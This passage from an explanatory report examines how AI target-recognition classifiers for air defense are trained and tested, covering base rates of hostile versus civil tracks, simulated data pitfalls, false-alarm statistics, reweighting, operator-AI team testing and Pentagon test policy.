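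Developers therefore simulate hostile tracks. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, write that earlier studies typically used simulated data too, without publishing the data or explaining how they generated them. Their dataset has 500 simulated flights for each of eight target types. Four types are military (fighter, bomber, military helicopter and air-to-air missile), three are civil (airliner, civilian helicopter and small civilian aircraft), and one is a small drone that could be either, so at least 50% of the flights are military. The dataset has no false tracks of the kind that may have led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

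The details of the simulation matter more than these shares. Bhutia and colleagues gave airliners and bombers the same range of speeds, 75 to 105 meters a second, or about 150 to 200 knots. Flight 655 was climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots shortly before the Vincennes fired. Under the published limits, the fighter is the only simulated airplane that can fly that fast, although the helicopters unrealistically can too. The program also uses the strength of the radar reflection, which might have indicated a large aircraft. But on speed alone, it would have learned to classify a track like Flight 655's as a fighter, and correcting the base rate would not have fixed this.

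The classifiers often confused bombers with airliners, so Bhutia and colleagues allowed the answer "bomber or airliner" and scored it as correct if the aircraft was either one. Their accuracy of 88% includes cases where the program did not decide between the two. Admitting uncertainty is better than guessing, but it leaves the crew to distinguish bombers from airliners, which is the most important distinction.

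A second program classified targets as hostile, suspicious or non-hostile with 93% accuracy. Bhutia and colleagues had labeled a stretch of flight as attacking if it met certain rules, such as the target pointing at the observer and getting closer. The program's inputs were how much of the time each rule held. Its high accuracy shows that it could largely recover the labeling rules, which is much easier than recognizing a real pilot's intentions. Under these rules, an airliner flying straight toward the observer counts as "suspicious".

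Simulation can also produce good results on other tests. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) describes a simulation study that labeled drone tracks with 99% accuracy.

Tests on radar images of vehicles suggest how much accuracy a program may lose when it moves from simulated to real data. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on simulated images and tested them on real ones from the MSTAR dataset. The classifiers reached 86% accuracy, and 87% when the training images included 30 simulated variations of the ground under each vehicle. Networks trained on real MSTAR images reach 99%. Earlier attempts with simulated images did worse. One group reached almost 95% on another dataset, whose simulated images closely matched the real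 vehicles, but only 66% under slightly less favorable conditions.

Camus and colleagues simulated every class, so the simulator's peculiarities did not distinguish one class from another. The risk is greater when a developer combines recorded civil traffic with simulated attackers. Recorded tracks have gaps and measurement errors, while simulated ones may be perfectly smooth. A network can then separate the classes by smoothness and score almost perfectly in any test with the same mix. In service every track is real, so the network would tend to classify them all as civil, including the attackers. This kind of imbalance would therefore cause misses, whereas hostile-heavy practice makes false alarms more likely.

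A developer can reduce the risk by simulating civil flights with the same program used for the attackers, or by giving the simulated attackers' tracks the gaps and errors a real radar would produce. Military aircraft that play attackers in exercises could provide real tracks for a check, although they fly the way their own side imagines the enemy would.

### What crews and classifiers learn from a skewed mix

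A hostile-heavy mix can teach both crews and classifiers to expect attackers, and can give them too little practice with harmless tracks to recognize them. A classifier's expectation can closely follow the proportions in its training data, and a developer can calculate it, but a person's is less predictable. Among students in Madhavan's study, frequent weapons in training raised false alarms far more when the test used new weapons than when it used familiar ones. Class proportions likewise affect a classifier most when the evidence is ambiguous. With strong evidence, such as a likelihood ratio of one million, the corrected score stays above 0.99 even at a base rate of 0.1%.

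The expectation is far easier to correct in a classifier than in a person. An engineer who knows the base rate can correct the classifier by changing one number, starting with the next track. Telling people the rate seems to do much less, at least when they judge quickly and by habit.

Lack of practice with harmless aircraft is hard to correct in both AI systems and crews, because developers must find varied examples and crews must spend time on them. People have some advantage because they can reason about cases they have never seen, as the air defense officer did when he asked why an attacker would fly so slowly. By contrast, Shaya's networks assigned most images of poorly covered vehicles to types that were better covered in the training data.

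The classifier's skew will last longer than a crew's, because its implied base rate does not change in service unless someone retrains or corrects it. After a year of peaceful traffic, it would still output 0.95 for the track in the example. In some experiments, people adjusted within a single session, although nobody has shown how long a criterion learned in military exercises lasts. Crews also respond to warnings and recent attacks without retraining, which helps when the danger is real and hurts otherwise.

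A classifier's error is the same in every copy of the software, so two ships using it with similar radar data will probably make the same mistake, and each crew may take the other ship's report as confirmation. Crews that trained differently may disagree about a track, as those of the Vincennes and the Sides did, and the disagreement can alert someone to a mistake.

A crew using a classifier can fail to account for the base rate or account for it twice. If only 0.1% of tracks are hostile, an operator who reads 0.95 from a network trained on balanced classes as the probability that a track is hostile will overestimate it about fiftyfold. But if the software has already reduced the figure to 0.019, an operator who discounts it again because nearly all traffic is friendly will dismiss almost every real attacker. The crew needs to know whether the software has applied a base rate and, if so,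 what it was.

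## Testing AI target recognition at the traffic mix it will meet

A crew can adjust a classifier's output for the share of hostile tracks around them only if someone has measured how often the classifier errs on each class. Many tests instead produce a single score, which depends on both the classifier and the mix of hostile and harmless examples in the test. That mix usually changes when the classifier enters service.

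### One program at two base rates

Suppose a program labels 90% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless tracks as hostile. The table shows its expected results on 10,000 tracks, first in a balanced test and then in traffic where one track in a thousand is hostile. Engineers call the first four rows, which count tracks by their true class and the program's label, a confusion matrix.

| | Balanced test | Expected traffic |
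|---|---|---|
| Hostile, called hostile | 4,500 | 9 |
| Hostile, called harmless (misses) | 500 | 1 |
| Harmless, called hostile (false alarms) | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless, called harmless | 4,950 | 9,890 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is higher in service than in the test, because most tracks in service are harmless and the program is better at recognizing those. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the program performs better in service, even though eleven of every twelve of its "hostile" calls there are wrong.

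The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the same in both columns because the calculation assumes that each class looks the same in both settings, which is often untrue. Suppose the 1% false-alarm rate is an average of 0.5% for cruising airliners, which made up 90% of the harmless test tracks, and 5.5% for airliners that had just taken off. Near an airport where the two kinds are equally common, the same program would raise false alarms on 3% of harmless tracks. A tester should report the rate for each kind of harmless aircraft and the average.

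### Curves, hours and square kilometers

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold for calling a track hostile. Neither rate depends on the proportion of tracks that are hostile, so a curve from a balanced test still applies in service if hostile and harmless tracks each look as they did in the test. Testers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a random hostile track scores higher than a random harmless one.

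The area under the ROC curve can be misleading when attackers are rare. If the program's scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, its area is 0.995 out of a possible 1. But for half of its "hostile" calls to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, its false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.065%, and at that threshold it catches only 65% of attackers. The useful part of the curve then lies within the leftmost thousandth of the plot's width. In a test with 5,000 harmless tracks, the estimate of that part would rest on only about three false alarms.

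A precision-recall curve plots precision against the hit rate, which computer scientists call recall. It makes the problem of rare attackers obvious, but only for one base rate. A program that guesses at random has a precision of 50% in a balanced test and 0.1% in the expected traffic, so comparing curves from tests with different mixes makes little sense. A tester who knows the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F at each threshold can redraw the curve for any base rate p:

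precision = pH ÷ (pH + (1−p)F)

Both curves require a count of harmless examples, but empty ground in a radar image has no natural unit to count. Testers of programs that search these images therefore usually count false alarms per square kilometer instead. If a program divides each square kilometer into 2,500 squares and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, a survey of 10,000 square kilometers produces 250,000 false alarms. The equivalent for air surveillance is false alarms per hour. In July 1988, 250 commercial flights a day passed through Oman's control center. At that volume, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm about every ten hours.

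A commander can use these figures to estimate how much extra work the program will create. However, they depend on how many harmless objects were present, so a rate measured over a desert does not apply to a city. They also depend on what counts as one decision. Suppose a program classifies each track 60 times, with a 0.1% chance of calling a harmless track hostile each time. If the errors are independent, it will call almost 6% of harmless tracks hostile at least once.

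### How many harmless passes are enough?

Patriot made about one error on friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties over Iraq in 2003. A program with that error rate per friendly pass would make no errors in 99.5% of tests with 100 friendly passes, and in 37% of tests with 20,500.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit r, a tester needs enough passes n that a program with exactly that rate would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

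(1−r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small r, n is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a limit of one in 20,500, the tester needs about 61,500 passes without an error. The Army's 1996 plan for testing Patriot included 28 friendly aircraft, so the Army would have had to repeat that test about 2,200 times.

A program that errs once in 205,000 passes on average, ten times better than the limit, would fail about a quarter of the time by making at least one error in 61,500 passes. Allowing one error would raise its chance of success to 92%, but the test would then need about 97,000 passes.

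The passes must also be independent, but passes on the same day share weather, routes and radar settings. A standard correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of passes in a group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises from 61,500 to about 366,000.

No air force will fly that many passes for a test. Testers can manage with fewer flights in several ways, but each relies on an assumption in place of the missing flights.

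### Replay and simulation

The cheapest source of harmless tracks is recorded air traffic. A tester can feed the recorded radar data and IFF replies to a new program and count how often it classifies an airliner as hostile. At 250 flights a day, eight months of recordings would contain 61,500 flights.

Replay is a reliable test only if future traffic resembles the recordings, which is doubtful if they come from peacetime and the program is for a war with jamming and damaged aircraft. It is also unreliable if the program would have changed what happened, because a recording cannot supply the answer to an IFF query that nobody sent or show whether an aircraft would have turned away after a warning. Replay also requires correctly labeled tracks, but people do much of the labeling and tend to overlook rare targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026)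 is a field experiment on bias in this kind of labeling.

Simulation can produce millions of passes, including dangerous ones that nobody would fly. A million simulated passes without an error would show that, in the simulator, the program errs less than once in about 333,000 passes. That limit applies to real aircraft only if the simulator includes the causes of real errors. If interference between two radars creates a false missile track once in 20,500 real passes and the simulator leaves out interference, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

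Testers therefore need real flights to check the simulator against, and these are often hard to pay for. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy, both of which lacked the resources to check their simulations, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### Testing hard cases and reweighting them

A tester can also include extra harmless aircraft of the kinds the program is most likely to get wrong, then correct for the extras by weighting the false-alarm rate for each kind by how common that kind is in real traffic. The weighted average is the overall false-alarm rate. The figures below are invented.

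| Kind of harmless aircraft | Share of traffic | Test passes | False alarms | Contribution per 100,000 real passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its route, with normal IFF replies | 98.9% | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Just after takeoff, or off its route | 1% | 2,000 | 4 | 2 |
| No working transponder | 0.1% | 2,000 | 40 | 2 |

The program raised 44 false alarms in 6,000 passes, or one in 136. After reweighting to match real traffic, the estimated rate is one in 25,000. The test showed where false alarms occur, while a test with 6,000 randomly chosen flights would probably have found none.

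Even if the program makes no errors in 2,000 passes by ordinary flights, the test does not prove that it is safe, because its true false-alarm rate for such flights could be as high as 0.15%. Ordinary flights are so common that the overall rate could then exceed one in 700. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by replaying recordings of ordinary flights, which are the easiest to record. If 200,000 of them produced no false alarms, ordinary flights would contribute at most 1.5 per 100,000 to the overall rate. It therefore makes sense to reserve staged flights for the hard cases.

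Reweighting gives an accurate estimate only if the traffic shares are accurate. If 1% rather than 0.1% of friendly aircraft have no working transponder, the estimate rises from one error in 25,000 passes to one in about 4,500. A war can easily cause a change of that size, and Mode 4 was already performing poorly in exercises before 2003. The method also assumes that the test aircraft are typical of their kind and that the tester has thought of every kind. The F/A-18 that Patriot destroyed in 2003 might not have fitted any of these rows, since the screen may have been showing a false track.

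### A threat-rich part and a realistic part

Realistic traffic contains too few attackers to measure how often a program misses them. If a program recognizes 29 out of 29 attackers, its hit rate is above 90% at 95% confidence. But if only 0.1% of tracks are attackers, a tester would need about 29,000 tracks to get 29 attackers. A program with a true hit rate of 95% would probably miss one or two of the 29, so a useful test needs more attackers. With 300, the margin of error for that program is about 2.5 percentage points.

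Part of the test should therefore be rich in threats but still include friendly aircraft, because some mistakes, like the Gettysburg's, happen mainly when friendly jets return during an attack. Neither a test with only attackers nor a recording of a quiet week would include that situation.

For a program with a fixed threshold, a tester could measure hits in the threat-rich part of a test and false alarms in ordinary traffic, then calculate precision for any mix. But some programs estimate the share of each class from their own output and adjust their scores as they run. During a simulated raid, such a program would become more likely to label a given track hostile, so its false-alarm rate in the raid would not apply to a quiet day. The tester has to run it at the expected mix too, and switch between the two mixes to see how quickly it adapts.

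The two parts also need separate pass marks, because a combined score can hide many false alarms, as it could have in the Army's 1996 plan. A planner who wants a single figure for false alarms can multiply the hourly rate in each situation by the hours a unit expects to spend in it, then add the results. Suppose a ship spends 2,000 quiet hours with one false alarm every 100 hours, and 10 hours under attack with two false alarms an hour. Each situation contributes 20 false alarms, although the attacks take up only 0.5% of the time.

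### Why the operator must take part

Reweighting works because a fixed program makes errors at the same rate whatever the mix. People do not, as the prevalence experiments showed.

Suppose an operator reviews every track that the program from the first table calls hostile, and approves or rejects an engagement. Independent evidence, such as flight plans, lets the operator separate hostile from harmless tracks with a d′ of 2. The operator considers wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an engagement equally bad, and sets the approval threshold that minimizes errors on the alerts that arrive. In the balanced test, 90 of every 91 alerts are correct, so the operator approves nearly all of them, including 89% of the false ones. In real traffic, only one alert in twelve is correct, and an operator who notices this will reject most of them.

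| Per 10,000 tracks at a 0.1% base rate | Predicted by reweighting the balanced test | If the operator adapts fully to real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers approved, of 10 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Harmless tracks approved, of 9,990 | 89 | 1.4 |

The balanced test gives far too many false alarms and more than twice as many attackers stopped. An operator who feared a miss more than a false alarm would approve more false alarms and stop more attackers. An operator fresh from hostile-heavy training might adapt only partly, with results anywhere between the two columns. The only way to find out how an operator will perform is to test them with the software at the expected mix.

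Recent experiments with AI advice, though not closely related to air defense, confirm that knowing how accurate a person and an AI are separately is not enough to predict how accurate they will be together. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers first answered on their own and then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time. No worker was more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice, but all of them improved with its help, and some then did better than 85%. They improved less when other people could see how much they relied on the AI, and one in four of the workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI's accuracy failed to do so.

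This matters for military tests because examiners are usually watching. An operator may overrule the software more often in front of an examiner than when working alone at night. Being watched could also make an operator overrule it less often, if the unit's commanders expect operators to trust the system, as Patriot's did. The experiment does not show how either effect changes when targets are rare.

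*RareLens* (2026), a study of AI help in diagnosing rare diseases, concluded that giving clinicians a high-performing model does not guarantee a benefit. It cites earlier work in which collaboration helped most when people and the model made different mistakes. In the operator example, the flight plans provided that difference. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had little to compare with the software's label, so their approval could add little protection. "Rare" also means something different in the study, because every patient has some disease to identify, whereas most tracks an air defense operator sees are no threat.

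There seems to be no public experiment in which air defense operators used an AI aid while attackers were as rare as in service. Such an experiment could be of manageable size. If the software flags 1% of harmless passes, the operator must approve fewer than one in 205 of these false alerts to keep the team's error rate below one in 20,500. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 615 false alerts with none approved. Replaying 61,500 harmless passes would produce that many, and at the expected base rate there would also be about 55 correct alerts. Reviewing all 670 alerts at two minutes each would take about 22 hours, which several crews could share.

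This shortcut skips the long quiet stretches between alerts, so its results are valid only if boredom and fatigue do not affect how crews perform. A tester could check this by having some crews stand full watches. Half the crews should also work without the software, because otherwise the test would measure how crews perform with it but not whether it helps.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules on testing such systems under realistic conditions. Training and test data should be "operationally representative", and testers must keep a separate set of test data that developers never see. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the environment where the system will operate. A tester could take this to include the share of hostile objects.

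However, the manual does not mention base rates, neutral objects or civil traffic. A test with 5,000 realistic tanks and 5,000 realistic trucks could seem representative, even if the program will encounter a thousand trucks for every tank. The hidden test data are supposed to use existing scenarios, such as defense planning scenarios. These presumably describe wars rather than quiet patrols, so they may well contain many threats.

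The manual requires testers to plan for metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Accuracy and precision change with the base rate, and recall takes no account of false alarms. Testers may add other metrics, but the manual does not specifically ask for the false-alarm rate. Someone who has accuracy A, precision P and recall R to enough decimal places can at least work out what share of the test was hostile:

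p = (1−A) ÷ (R/P + 1 − 2R)

For the balanced test in the first table, this gives 0.055/0.11, or 50%. The false-alarm rate is then pR(1−P) ÷ (P(1−p)), or 1%. Requiring both error rates and the number of tracks of each kind would be simpler.

The manual covers operators more thoroughly. It requires testers to evaluate the people and the software as a team, including whether users can predict what the system will do and recognize when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers must also make it possible to detect changes in the incoming data after the system enters service. If they include the share of traffic in each class, they could discover that the traffic no longer matches the test.

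The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing while a system is still in development, warns that average performance often describes machine learning systems poorly because a small change in the input can cause a sudden failure. Ordinary test plans sample a range of conditions on the assumption that performance changes smoothly between them. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers measure worst-case performance separately, by searching for failures and using each result to choose the next trial.

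Such a search can find an error that 100 ordinary passes would miss, but it doesn't show how often the error will occur, because the testers chose the conditions to cause it. To estimate that rate, they would still need to know how common those conditions are in real traffic, as in the reweighting example.

The guidebook also summarizes a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, a review panel must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for "risk to non-targets". This requirement comes closest to a rule about harmless objects, but the summary does not specify how many a test should include.

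These rules may soon change. In March 2026, DOT&E announced plans to work with other offices to overhaul test policy and manuals, and to use data from systems already in operation. Such data could supply the recorded traffic for replay. In July, the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name for itself) still had the December 2024 version in its official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*. In December 2025, GAO had made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including regular input from users. The Pentagon accepted seven fully and five partly, and rejected one.

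The test office judged testing adequate in 16 of the 26 evaluations it covered in fiscal 2025, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included too little data, simulations that nobody had properly checked, and ranges that did not allow realistic operations. None of the listed reasons specifically concerns the mix of hostile and harmless objects, though unrealistic operations could include an unrealistic mix.

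The office now has fewer people to examine such questions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, and recovered only to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversees dropped from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because of cuts and partly because the office merged some entries on its list.

The tests may also be harder for outsiders to check. In August 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon described the removal as a security measure. According to the watchdog group POGO, which posted its own links to the reports, only the office's links had been removed by 17 August and the files were still online.

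NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. Without monitoring, a program that passed its test at one traffic mix could operate for years at another before anyone noticed the difference.
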